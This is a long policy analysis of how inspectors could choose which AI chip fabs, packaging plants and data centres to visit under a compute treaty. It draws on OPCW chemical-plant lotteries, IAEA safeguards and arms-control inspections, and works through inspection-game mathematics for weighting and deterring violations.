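The small country has 2% of the plants but a 17% chance of being drawn. If its four plants score 300, 60, 30 and 10, the highest-scoring plant has a 7.5% chance of being drawn and the lowest 2.7%, so a plant with 30 times the score is less than three times as likely to be drawn. The small country's least relevant plant, with a score of 10, is about six times as likely to be drawn as a plant with a score of 100 in the large country.

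The Convention allows at most two inspections of any plant a year. Each country's annual limit is three inspections plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared (including Schedule 3 sites), or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. If the draw puts a country over its limit, the OPCW moves the extra inspections to other countries.

### How well the scores steer the visits

The pools are the main way the method directs visits to high-scoring plants. In the plan for 2022, plants with scores of at least 100 made up 22% of the list but received 40% of the visits, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). In 2019 they made up 16% of the list and received 31% of the visits. Both shares of visits are clearly higher than an unweighted lottery would give, but lower than the 54% the OPCW expected in 2011.

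Within a pool, a plant's score makes little difference to whether it is chosen. The table shows this for Pool A, using the 2020 to 2023 editions of the report. High scores are 100 or more and low scores are below 10. The figures for 2020 to 2022 are for planned visits, because the pandemic stopped many visits from taking place.

| Year | High scorers: share of pool | High scorers: share of visits | Low scorers: share of pool | Low scorers: share of visits | Countries due at least one industrial inspection |
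|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35% | 34.5% | 8% | 17.7% | 52% |
| 2020 | 33% | 34% | 16% | 33% | 61% |
| 2021 | 34% | 38% | 14% | 24% | 56% |
| 2022 | 37% | 42% | 14% | 25% | 53% |

High-scoring plants got a slightly larger share of visits in the last two years, but in 2022 the gap of five percentage points came to only about six visits, which could be luck. Low-scoring plants got a much larger share every year than they would have if the OPCW had picked from Pool A at random.

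The formula probably explains why. Even a country whose plants are all unremarkable has a top third, so some of its plants enter Pool A with very low scores. If the country is small, those plants also benefit from the geographical points. The caps have a similar effect because they move visits away from the countries with the most plants.

The OPCW has changed its assessment of its selection method more than it has changed the method. The OPCW (2015) judged that the 2014 selection had met its aims for relevance and geography. The 2020 edition said that the method only partially achieved its goals and recommended improvements. The 2021 edition concluded that the method achieved its goals, but still advised giving scores more weight within each pool. The 2022 and 2023 editions repeated the finding that scores had little effect within pools, but dropped the advice.

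The March 2023 report appears to be the latest public one on how well the method performs. Governments were still discussing the subject in 2024, in their consultations on industrial inspections. There is no sign of a new formula.

### Relevance against fairness

The Convention requires the OPCW to choose these plants at random, weighted by equitable geographical distribution, what the OPCW knows about each plant, and proposals from member countries. Governments have argued over all three factors for most of the Convention's history.

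Between 2002 and 2007 the OPCW drew a country, giving each an equal chance, and then drew a plant within it. A country's only plant was therefore as likely to be picked as all the plants combined in a country with a thousand. In 2008 the OPCW replaced this with a single draw based on the square-root formulas above, so that countries with more plants received more inspections, though not in full proportion. A conference of member countries that year also noted that directing visits to more relevant plants would be desirable, which led to the pools in 2011.

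Sengupta and Hassan tested the geographical formulas. They assumed that an inspection had the same small chance of finding a violation at any plant, and calculated the average number of countries where inspectors would find at least one. In one of their cases, the average was 0.949 when every country had an equal chance of inspection, 0.978 under the formula adopted in 2008, and 0.982 under the best possible formula. By this measure, the options governments were arguing over differed by about 3%. But the test leaves out relevance. If violations are much more likely at a few kinds of plant, a formula that directs visits to them could increase detections by far more than 3%.

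Member countries' proposals for which plants to inspect have never been part of the draw. Under a joint American and Swiss plan in March 2004, governments would have given nomination points to plants they wanted inspected. A Dutch diplomat leading the talks put forward another version in May 2005, and a third followed on 22 May 2007. Three days later the Director-General announced the method that took effect in 2008, which used the geographical and technical parts of the third version but left out the nominations. The 2011 method also omits them, so the OPCW still describes it as an interim measure until governments reach an agreement.

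Letting governments nominate plants for inspection could help because a government may know something about a plant that its declaration doesn't show. But governments might use nominations to harass rivals or get a look at a competitor's factory, and a small country without an intelligence service would have little to nominate. When a lottery chooses the plant, the OPCW can defend its choice by pointing to the published formula, and the country being inspected doesn't have to treat the visit as an accusation.

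Under guidelines from 2011, the OPCW also aims to carry out an industrial inspection each year in at least half, and preferably 60%, of the countries with plants open to inspection. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) shows that the guidelines were still in force in July 2025. The OPCW reached 60% in only one of the four years in the table. In 2025 its inspectors visited 39 countries, which was just under half if about 80 still had plants open to inspection.

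This will get harder, because most countries are running out of plants that inspectors haven't seen. By 2022 three-quarters of the countries had almost none left, and the OPCW expected another 15 countries to follow within a few years. Only four or five would still have many. The largest of these had roughly 350 in each of the three pools, or more than 1,000 in all. At the maximum of 20 visits a year, inspectors would need over 50 years to see them all.

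Five countries at their caps could receive at most 100 visits a year. To fill a programme of 130 or more, the OPCW would have to use the remaining visits on plants it had already inspected. But some governments have complained about frequent repeat visits, and in 2019 the OPCW changed its selection method to make quick returns less likely. Eventually, governments will probably have to accept more repeat visits, raise the cap or stop expecting an even spread of inspections.

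### Would the method work for AI hardware?

A weighted lottery could suit smaller AI data centres, since inspectors could visit only a small share of them, as with chemical plants. Inspectors could score the sites using the register of clusters that the 2025 draft treaty would require. The random part of the lottery would deter owners of low-scoring sites from breaking the rules, at little cost.

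The OPCW's exact formulas would be a bad fit for the top of the AI supply chain, where a few sites matter far more than the rest. Suppose one country has ten data centres in a single pool, and inspectors score each by its capacity in H100-equivalents. One has 500,000 and the others have 1,000 each. In a single draw, the large site would have a 54% chance of being chosen and each small one about 5%, so a site 500 times as large would be only about 11 times as likely to get a visit. Inspectors would do better to visit every very large site and choose among the others by lottery.

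The country caps would cause even more trouble. If Taiwan declared 20 chip plants, the OPCW's rule would allow only four inspections a year there, although TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processor dies in Taiwan. Chemical plants are spread over 80 countries, so a cap moves some inspections elsewhere but doesn't exclude most of the industry. An AI agreement with the same cap would prevent most inspections in the country with the largest number of relevant plants. Taiwan, or China on its behalf, might well ask for a cap anyway.

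Owners could also lower their scores by declaring one site as several. Four chemical plants on one site have an N factor of 8, but declared as four sites they would have a factor of 1 each, for a total of 4. An AI score that rose faster than size would give owners the same incentive, which is another reason to settle early what counts as one site.

A plant's score is only as reliable as the declarations it is based on. In 2024, 76 of the 102 governments that reported on the previous year's chemical activities did so on time. Trade records were much worse. The OPCW reported discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of listed chemicals that were large enough to declare. Most of these are presumably clerical, since the OPCW works with the governments concerned to resolve them. AI chips are easier to check because inspectors can count them one by one and read their identity numbers. Even so,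 mismatches would probably be common at first, and a new inspectorate would need staff to resolve them.

Learning which features matter would also take time. The OPCW developed its score in 2000 and corrected the product weights 11 years later, using what inspectors had found. Inspectors of AI sites would have to guess their first weights. They could check those weights sooner by making some visits purely at random and comparing the results with the scores.

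The main limitation is that the lottery can't pick a hidden plant, because the OPCW scores only declared ones. The Convention allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, but no country requested one in 2024.

In Syria, inspectors are instead looking for undeclared sites. The OPCW believes that more than 100 locations there may have been involved in the former government's chemical weapons programme. In the year to March 2026, its staff visited 20 of them, interviewed people who had worked on the programme and collected thousands of documents. In August 2025, some of these people told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not get there safely until January 2026, by which time the cylinders had gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. AI chips can be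 moved by lorry just as easily, so a tip about a hidden data centre might be of little use if inspectors took five months to get there.

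## How have nuclear inspectors chosen declared sites and reached undeclared ones?

The IAEA can visit a much larger share of its nuclear sites than the OPCW can of its chemical plants. Most of the roughly 700 facilities it monitors get a full stocktaking once a year, so it mainly has to decide how much more to do at each one. That depends largely on how quickly a government could turn the material there into a weapon. The IAEA can also ask to visit undeclared sites, but governments don't always let it in.

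### How the IAEA sets priorities among declared sites

Nuclear inspectors mostly check the material balances that operators report through their governments. They count items, weigh containers and take samples. They aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Baker notes that critics think a bomb would need only a half to an eighth of the IAEA's amounts.

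According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), inspectors aim to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for uranium that would first need enrichment or time in a reactor. The IAEA also aims for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance that a check will find a loss, depending on the material and the purpose of the check.

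Operators can prepare for regular visits. Some therefore file reports in an electronic "mailbox", which records the time and prevents later changes, and keep the reported items in place for a set period. Inspectors then visit at random, and an operator who has left something out can't correct the report after hearing that they are coming. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had arrangements for random short-notice visits at 46 facilities and for unannounced visits at 50.

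### Following one route to a weapon

Under rules from the late 1980s, the IAEA checked plants of the same type in much the same way in every country. It now also studies how each country could obtain weapons material, and plans its checks to match. By the end of 2022 it had drawn up such plans for 133 countries, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

The 2014 document gives the example of a country with two declared facilities, a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The government could take uranium from the plant and use a secret workshop to make it into targets, which are pieces of uranium that turn partly into plutonium inside a reactor. It could then put the targets in the declared reactor without reporting them and extract the plutonium at a second secret site. The IAEA would set a separate detection goal for each of these four steps.

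The document doesn't give probabilities for the steps, but made-up ones show how effort moves between facilities. Listner, Canty and colleagues multiply the chances of missing each step to get the chance of missing the whole route in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. Suppose the IAEA has a 10% chance of noticing the secret workshop and a 20% chance of noticing the extraction site. Suppose also that the government has a second route, secretly buying the uranium abroad, with a 10% chance of discovery.

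| Chance of detection at the two declared facilities | Uranium from the plant | Uranium bought in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 50%, reactor 50% | 82% | 68% |
| Plant 90%, reactor 50% | 96% | 68% |
| Plant 20%, reactor 90% | 94% | 94% |

More inspection work at the conversion plant does not protect against the second route. Moving effort from the plant to the reactor protects against both routes, because both need the reactor. When the IAEA sets priorities, it considers how many routes a detection goal covers, as well as the country's technical abilities, how close the material is to weapons use, and how well inspectors could detect the step.

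Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* describes two ways the IAEA can adjust safeguards to a particular country. If a country could build centrifuges, the IAEA might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. If the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it might accept a longer delay or a lower chance of detection for spent fuel at power reactors, because the plutonium in that fuel is much less useful to a government that has nowhere to extract it.

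Poor cooperation doesn't change these priorities, because it opens no new route to a weapon. Cooley and Moran say it may still lead to more inspections, since inspectors need to do more work to reach the same confidence. The IAEA now has software that helps its staff apply the method consistently. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software sets a detection target for each step and gives the minimum frequency and intensity of checks needed to meet it.

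The weakest numbers in any such calculation are those for the secret steps. Listner and colleagues call estimating them an unsolved task and suggest four methods. The simplest assumes that a full set of checks for secret sites is as good as a full set at declared ones, with a 90% chance of detection, but they admit that this assumption would be almost impossible to confirm. Another method is to count past successes and failures, but there are few. Baker cites a list of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so reclassifying one would move the estimate by 14 percentage points. For a route that avoids every declared facility, the whole result would depend on guesses like these.

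### A fixed number of visits

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage depots. Russia had about 35 declared facilities, so American inspectors could visit roughly half of them in a year.

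Under New START, inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before they landed, but named the base only after arriving in the country. Within an hour of being named, the base had to stop moving missiles and other equipment covered by the treaty. At a missile base, the team could then choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the number remained clear, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The United States and Russia also exchanged data regularly, so inspectors arrived with a declared figure to check. The Americans could examine at most ten missiles a year this way, but Russian commanders couldn't know in advance which missiles they would choose.

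Like the OPCW's lottery, the quota meant that nobody had to treat a visit as an accusation. But the quota covered only declared facilities, and both governments relied on satellites and spies to find any undeclared ones.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia had offered to do this for a year without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspectors might have reduced that doubt by counting warheads at a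 few bases.

### Watching the gate of a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also set yearly quotas for inspections, but the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk needed closer attention. The plant assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors on an occasional visit could see what was there that day, but would learn little about what left the plant during the rest of the year.

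Up to 30 American monitors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its exits year-round, without entering the production buildings. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. They inspected vehicles and cargo large enough to hold a banned missile, using tape measures, scales and, when necessary, an X-ray scanner. They could also have up to eight missile canisters opened each year.

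Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, though monitoring at Votkinsk continued until 2009 under another treaty. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Baker estimates the accusation came about five years after development began. Monitors at Votkinsk would probably have missed the missile anyway, because a different Russian company designed it. New START's negotiators left out exit monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

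The monitors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. Baker suggests watching the gates of a chip fab, but a standard carrier for 25 wafers fits easily in a car and could hold about 1,500 dies the size of an H100's. Monitors at a fab would therefore need to check cars and bags as well as lorries, or rely on cameras and wafer counts inside the plant.

### How inspectors get to undeclared sites

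The IAEA learned in 1991 that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the agency's inspectors were visiting. In response, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors "complementary access" to any building on a nuclear site, as well as to mines, equipment factories and other places that governments must now report.

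Inspectors can also ask to visit any other place in the country, but they have less freedom there. They must begin by taking environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up traces of nuclear material. They can look around and use other instruments only if the samples leave a question unresolved. A government that can't provide access has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, such as by giving access to a neighbouring site.

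In countries without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can in principle inspect undeclared sites, but only through special inspections. Baker finds that in practice it requests one only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. It has made very few requests. Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to reveal what the old regime had done, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

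The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW has carried out the procedure only in exercises. A government that demanded one would be making a public accusation, might reveal its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. Members have usually asked each other for explanations instead. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

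Inspectors also need to know which sites to ask to visit. Baker reviewed the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. In all four countries, something other than the IAEA's normal procedures first led it to the site.

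Even with the Additional Protocol, the search for undeclared activities can take years. In 2021 the IAEA was still working out whether there were any in 60 of the 132 countries that had both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) again gives the number as 60.

### The two sites in North Korea

North Korea began accepting full IAEA inspections in 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors checked this by taking samples at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium indicates when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several rounds of extraction over about three years. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it declared,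 but the IAEA couldn't tell whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

American satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon that appeared to store waste from plutonium extraction, and that North Korea seemed to have disguised with soil and plants. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. In February 1993 the IAEA formally asked for a special inspection of both places. North Korea called them military sites and refused.

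The IAEA's governing board looked at the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the country to the UN Security Council in April, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze, but the deal postponed the question of the plutonium it had already produced. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA never got the inspection it had asked for and has done no safeguards work in the country since April 2009.

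The IAEA seems to have chosen the sites well. The accounts showed that something was missing, and the images then narrowed the search to two places. An AI inspectorate could likewise combine a shortfall in chip records with an image of an unexplained building, but governments would need to decide in advance what happens if a country refuses access. The IAEA could at least report North Korea without proving that it was building a bomb, because the agency's rules allow a report when inspectors cannot verify a country's declarations.

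### What can disappear before inspectors arrive

| Type of visit | Number allowed | Notice | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | Depends on the facility and material | Usually at least 24 hours; none at some facilities | In use |
| New START inspection | 18 a year | 32 hours before arrival in the country | Treaty expired in February 2026 |
| INF inspection | 20 a year at first, later 15 and then 10 | 16 hours before arrival in the country | Inspections ended in 2001; the US left in 2019 |
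| IAEA complementary access | No fixed number | 24 hours; two hours or less if inspectors are already on the site | In use where the Additional Protocol applies |
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed number | Agreed with the government | Available but very rare |
| Chemical challenge inspection | No fixed number | 12 hours before arrival in the country | Available but apparently never used |

Inspectors can wait much longer for access than the formal notice period. In a challenge inspection, the country gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site, which makes five days in total. The country must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, so a full day can pass after the notice before any recording is required. In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran for access to two undeclared places. The protocol set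 a 24-hour limit, but inspectors waited about seven months.

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes arrive late and still find evidence, because uranium leaves traces. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. By the time the IAEA took samples there in February 2019, containers had disappeared, but inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. They later found such particles at the other two Iranian sites.

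AI chips leave no such particles, so the length of the delay would matter more. Suppose a hidden data centre has 1,000 chips in 125 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms, and two people with a lift can remove a server in half an hour. Five teams of two could empty the building in under 13 hours. Removing 100,000 chips within 24 hours would take about 260 teams and many lorries. A day's notice might therefore be acceptable for a very large site, but for a small one inspectors would need to arrive almost unannounced or have someone watch the exits from the moment of the request. Empty racks and heavy cooling would still look suspicious, but they wouldn't show how many chips had been there.

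Managed access limits what inspectors see once they are inside a site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to enter only some rooms, which the inspectors pick at random. The host must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that the areas it keeps closed are unrelated to the suspected violation. The Additional Protocol has similar rules to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons.

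Random room checks are much better at finding a large violation than a small one. If inspectors can enter ten of 50 rooms, they have a 20% chance of finding evidence kept in just one room, and about a 92% chance if it is spread over ten. A hundred AI chips would fit in one room, so inspectors who suspect a small cluster should insist on at least a brief look into every room with enough power and cooling to run them. They could count the chips with the screens off, so the visit need not reveal what the computers are doing.

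### Does the comparison with AI chips hold?

Baker finds several similarities between nuclear material and AI chips. Both have civilian and military uses, both belong to companies as well as governments, and inspectors can account for both. But inspectors can count chips, whereas much nuclear material is powder or liquid that operators can measure only approximately.

The IAEA's way of setting deadlines could also work for data centres. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 diverted chips would take about 290 days to reach that limit and 100,000 would take about 29. By the IAEA's logic, inspectors would check a site with 100,000 chips about once a month, and one with 10,000 once or twice a year. They would have to shorten these intervals as chips improved.

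The nuclear rules for undeclared places would be harder to copy. Baker acknowledges that AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling. This affects detection, and it may also make inspections harder for governments to accept. They agreed to let the IAEA ask for access almost anywhere partly on the understanding that inspectors would begin by wiping a few surfaces, whereas inspectors looking for chips would have to enter rooms and look at equipment from the start.

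An undeclared AI site would also be weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than an undeclared nuclear one. Governments rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, but a company might have 1,000 AI chips in an unregistered building because it hadn't read the rules. Many visits would end with a late registration and perhaps a fine. Something like complementary access, which inspectors can request without accusing anyone, would therefore suit these cases better than a challenge inspection, which governments are afraid to use.

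Chip inspectors would have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because leading-edge AI chips come from a few plants, while uranium comes from many mines and companies. In a route analysis, those plants would resemble the reactor in the earlier example, since most routes to new chips pass through them. But checks there do not protect against the diversion of existing chips.

Baker is cautiously optimistic and outlines at least five layers of checks against large numbers of chips at undeclared locations. Baker judges that the checks on production and transfers alone could catch any particular attempt at least 90% of the time. That is plausible for new chips if inspectors have full access to the fabs, but nobody has tested it. The layers for finding chips already at a hidden site look weaker. They include satellite images, which work poorly for small data centres, and challenge inspections,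 which no government seems to have tried even for chemical weapons.

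## How should a small number of inspections be spread over many sites?

Inspectors who can make only a few visits should choose sites by a weighted random draw in which few sites are certain to be visited. If they visited only the sites at the top of a ranked list, a violator could use one just below the cutoff. Sites where a violation could do more harm should have a higher chance of a visit, and the weights should also depend on how reliably a visit would find the violation. Inspectors can deter violators with fewer visits if the penalties are severe.

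### Drawing from equal sites

Suppose that inspectors have no reason to prefer any of N sites, that m of the sites are breaking the rules, and that inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. If a visit to a violator always succeeds, then

Detection probability = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − m, n) is the number of those choices that include no violator, so the fraction is the chance of missing every violator. With 100 sites and ten visits, the formula gives a 10% chance of finding a single violator, as in the earlier example, and about a 42% chance of finding at least one of five. To reach a 90% chance, inspectors would need 90 visits if there is one violator, but only 37 if there are five.

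Inspectors can also visit a violator and miss the violation. If each such visit has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that ten visits find at least one violation falls from 10% to 5% with one violator, and from 42% to about 23% with five.

*SciCheck* (2026) tested a formula of this kind on records of AI training. A verifier checked the records by re-running ten randomly chosen segments of each training run. According to the formula, a forged run with 10% of its segments fabricated had at most a 35% chance of passing. In the tests, 31% to 49% of such runs passed, depending on the type of model. For the type with the worst result, 22 of 45 forged runs passed, and in 21 of those the verifier had not drawn a single fabricated segment. The re-runs worked well, but the draws were unlucky. An inspectorate that made one draw a year would learn little about its detection probability from a few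 years of results.

Repeating the draw helps if the violation continues. A 10% chance each year becomes 41% after five years and 65% after ten. In theory, inspectors could raise these figures to 50% and 100% by never returning to a site until they had seen all 100, but the owner of a site visited in the first year could then start a violation knowing that nobody would be back for nine years. These calculations also assume that each visit is an independent chance to find the violation, but inspectors who overlook a hidden room once may well overlook it again.

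The same mathematics applies to sampling chips instead of sites. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips save a fingerprint of the model they are training, at random moments about once every ten days. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for fingerprints from a forbidden training run. If an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check 771 a year for a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days, a run of about 10^25 operations. A run 13 times as large would occupy a bigger share of the chips, so checking 60 a year would be enough.

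### When the violator knows the plan

Inspectors have to consider how violators will respond to their plan, because violators don't choose sites at random. Mathematicians call this problem an inspection game. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace it to work by Dresher and Kuhn in the 1960s on arms reduction treaties. In the version that seems to fit an AI agreement best, the violator knows each site's chance of inspection but not which sites the inspectors have selected.

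Let v be the harm from an undetected violation at a site, p the site's chance of inspection, and d the chance that a visit finds the violation. Inspectors miss a violation there with probability 1 − pd, so

Expected harm = v(1 − pd)

A violator who wants to do as much harm as possible will pick the site where this number is highest. Inspectors can lower it by moving some of their effort there from sites where it is lower. They can keep doing this until every site they cover has the same expected harm, which we can call t. Any further change would raise the expected harm somewhere, and the violator would go there. Setting v(1 − pd) equal to t gives

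p = (1 − t/v) / d

A site where v is less than t needs no visits, because even a violation that was sure to succeed there would do less harm than the violator can expect to do elsewhere. The chances of inspection at all the covered sites must add up to the number of visits, which determines t.

Take an invented country with four fabs, ten packaging plants and 40 data centres, where v is 10, 6 and 2 respectively and a visit always finds a violation. With six visits, suppose that inspectors cover only the fabs and packaging plants:

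4(1 − t/10) + 10(1 − t/6) = 6

This gives t = 3.87, which is more than 2, so leaving out the data centres was correct. With 12 visits, the same equation would give a value of t below 2, so inspectors have to add the data centres, and t becomes 1.90.

| Kind of site | Number | Harm (v) | Chance of a visit with six inspections | Chance of a visit with 12 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | 4 | 10 | 61% | 81% |
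| Packaging plant | 10 | 6 | 35% | 68% |
| Data centre | 40 | 2 | 0% | 5% |

The data centres get no visits until the inspectors have about ten to allocate. After that, roughly nine-tenths of additional visits go to data centres because there are so many of them, and the benefit of each visit drops sharply. The inspectors would need about 32 visits to get the expected harm down to 1.

To carry out the six-visit plan, inspectors need a draw that always picks exactly six sites and gives each site its intended chance of a visit. They could arrange the 14 fabs and packaging plants in random order along a line, giving each a segment as long as its chance of a visit. The chances add up to six, so the line is six units long. The inspectors would then pick a random point in the first unit and visit the site at that point and the five sites at one-unit steps after it.

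### Why a fixed ranking fails

| How inspectors choose | Expected harm with six visits | Expected harm with 12 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Every site has the same chance | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| The highest-ranked sites, every year | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The weighted draw above | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The table shows the expected harm if the violator picks the site that is best for them under each plan. Inspectors who follow a fixed ranking visit all four fabs and then as many packaging plants as they can. Even with 12 visits they leave some packaging plants out, and a violator at one of these is sure to succeed, so doubling the number of visits does not reduce the expected harm. Giving every site an equal chance of inspection is even worse in this example, because most visits go to data centres and the fabs are rarely inspected.

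Under the six-visit plan, a violator at a data centre runs no risk of inspection. The plan is right to allow this if the harm figures are correct, but inspectors will have guessed some of them. Reserving one of the six visits for a randomly chosen data centre would raise t from 3.87 to 4.35. Each data centre would have only a 2.5% chance of a visit, so this would do little to stop a violation at any particular one.

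The main benefit of the random visit would be information. If four of the 40 data centres were much more dangerous than their scores suggested, ten years of random visits without repeats would have a 70% chance of reaching at least one of them. The OPCW reserves some visits for low-scoring plants, which should help in the same way.

### When some visits are less reliable

A site where inspectors often miss violations needs more visits, so a lower d raises p in the formula. Suppose visits to packaging plants in the example find a violation only half the time. With six visits, each packaging plant's chance of a visit should rise from 35% to 39%, while each fab's should fall from 61% to 52%. Expected harm rises from 3.9 to 4.8.

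With 12 visits, inspectors should go to each packaging plant with a probability of 93%. With slightly more visits, they could go to every packaging plant each year, but that would still leave an expected harm of 3 at each one. Visiting other sites more often could not bring the worst case below that. To reduce it further, inspectors would have to visit the packaging plants a second time or inspect them better, for example by counting HBM deliveries.

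*Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) gives the general solution to a related problem, in which somebody hides many identical items in places of different sizes. Bahamondes and Dahan find that inspectors should always visit some of the places where inspections are least reliable. Other places are too small to be worth a visit, so the hider fills them.

For example, suppose a violator has 12,000 chips, two warehouses that can hold 10,000 each, and 20 rooms that can hold 500 each. Inspectors can visit only one of the 22 places, and they find every chip there. The violator's best plan is to put 500 chips in every room and 1,000 in each warehouse. The inspectors' best plan is to choose a warehouse at random, where they find 1,000 chips and miss the other 11,000.

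This result fits smuggling, where the smuggler loses only the goods that are found. Under an AI agreement, finding 1,000 hidden chips would probably expose the whole scheme. A violator would then do better to put all 12,000 chips in the two warehouses, or in a place the inspectors don't know about, because using all 22 places makes discovery certain.

One visit may also reveal violations elsewhere. For instance, an inspector at a packaging plant can compare its records with a fab's shipments. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) studies inspection points that cover overlapping targets. It shows that the inspectors' best choice of points becomes very hard to compute as a network grows, and it develops approximate methods and tests them on gas pipeline networks. The problem would be much smaller for a handful of chip plants,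 but inspectors would need to know how much each visit reveals about other sites, which nobody seems to have measured.

Inspectors must also choose between many short visits and a few long ones. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for two inspected parties. If the first hours of an inspection are the most productive, inspectors should divide their time between both parties. If a short visit reveals almost nothing, they should choose one party at random and spend all their time there. Counting chips from a random sample probably calls for short visits, and searching a fab for hidden machines probably calls for long ones.

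### How many visits would deter a violation

The plans so far assume that somebody will break the rules and try to limit the harm. Inspectors would prefer that nobody tried. Suppose that a violator gains G if nobody finds the violation and loses L if somebody does. Breaking the rules is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − pd) × G > pd × L

A penalty therefore deters the violator when

pd > G / (G + L)

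Inspectors need a detection probability above 50% if the penalty equals the gain, but only a little over 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the same threshold in different notation.

The table applies it to the 54 sites in the example, assuming that a violator's gain equals v and that a visit always succeeds.

| Penalty (L) | Chance needed at each fab | At each packaging plant | At each data centre | Total visits |
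|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 38% | 17% | 12.4 |
| 15 | 40% | 29% | 12% | 9.2 |
| 30 | 25% | 17% | 6% | 5.2 |

With a penalty of 30, chances slightly higher than these would deter violations at every site, and six visits would be enough. This spreads the visits much more thinly than the earlier six-visit plan, which never covered the data centres. Under that plan, a violator facing the same penalty would avoid the fabs and packaging plants but could break the rules freely at a data centre. The thin spread is better if the penalty is dependable, but otherwise the earlier plan is safer because it limits the harm from a violator who doesn't fear getting caught.

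The threshold is higher if the violator keeps the gain after getting caught. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models offenders who pay a penalty but keep what they gained, so the threshold becomes G/L. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, it rises from 25% to 33%. With a penalty of 10, even certain detection would not deter. AI agreements could easily face this problem, because a government that has finished training a forbidden model can copy it before the inspectors arrive, and taking away its chips would not undo the training.

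### Publishing the odds but not the draw

When one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, inspectors lose nothing by telling violators how likely an inspection is. Bahamondes and Dahan point out in their hide-and-seek study that neither side in such a contest benefits from seeing the other's odds. The inspectors' plan already assumes that the violator will make the best possible response to it.

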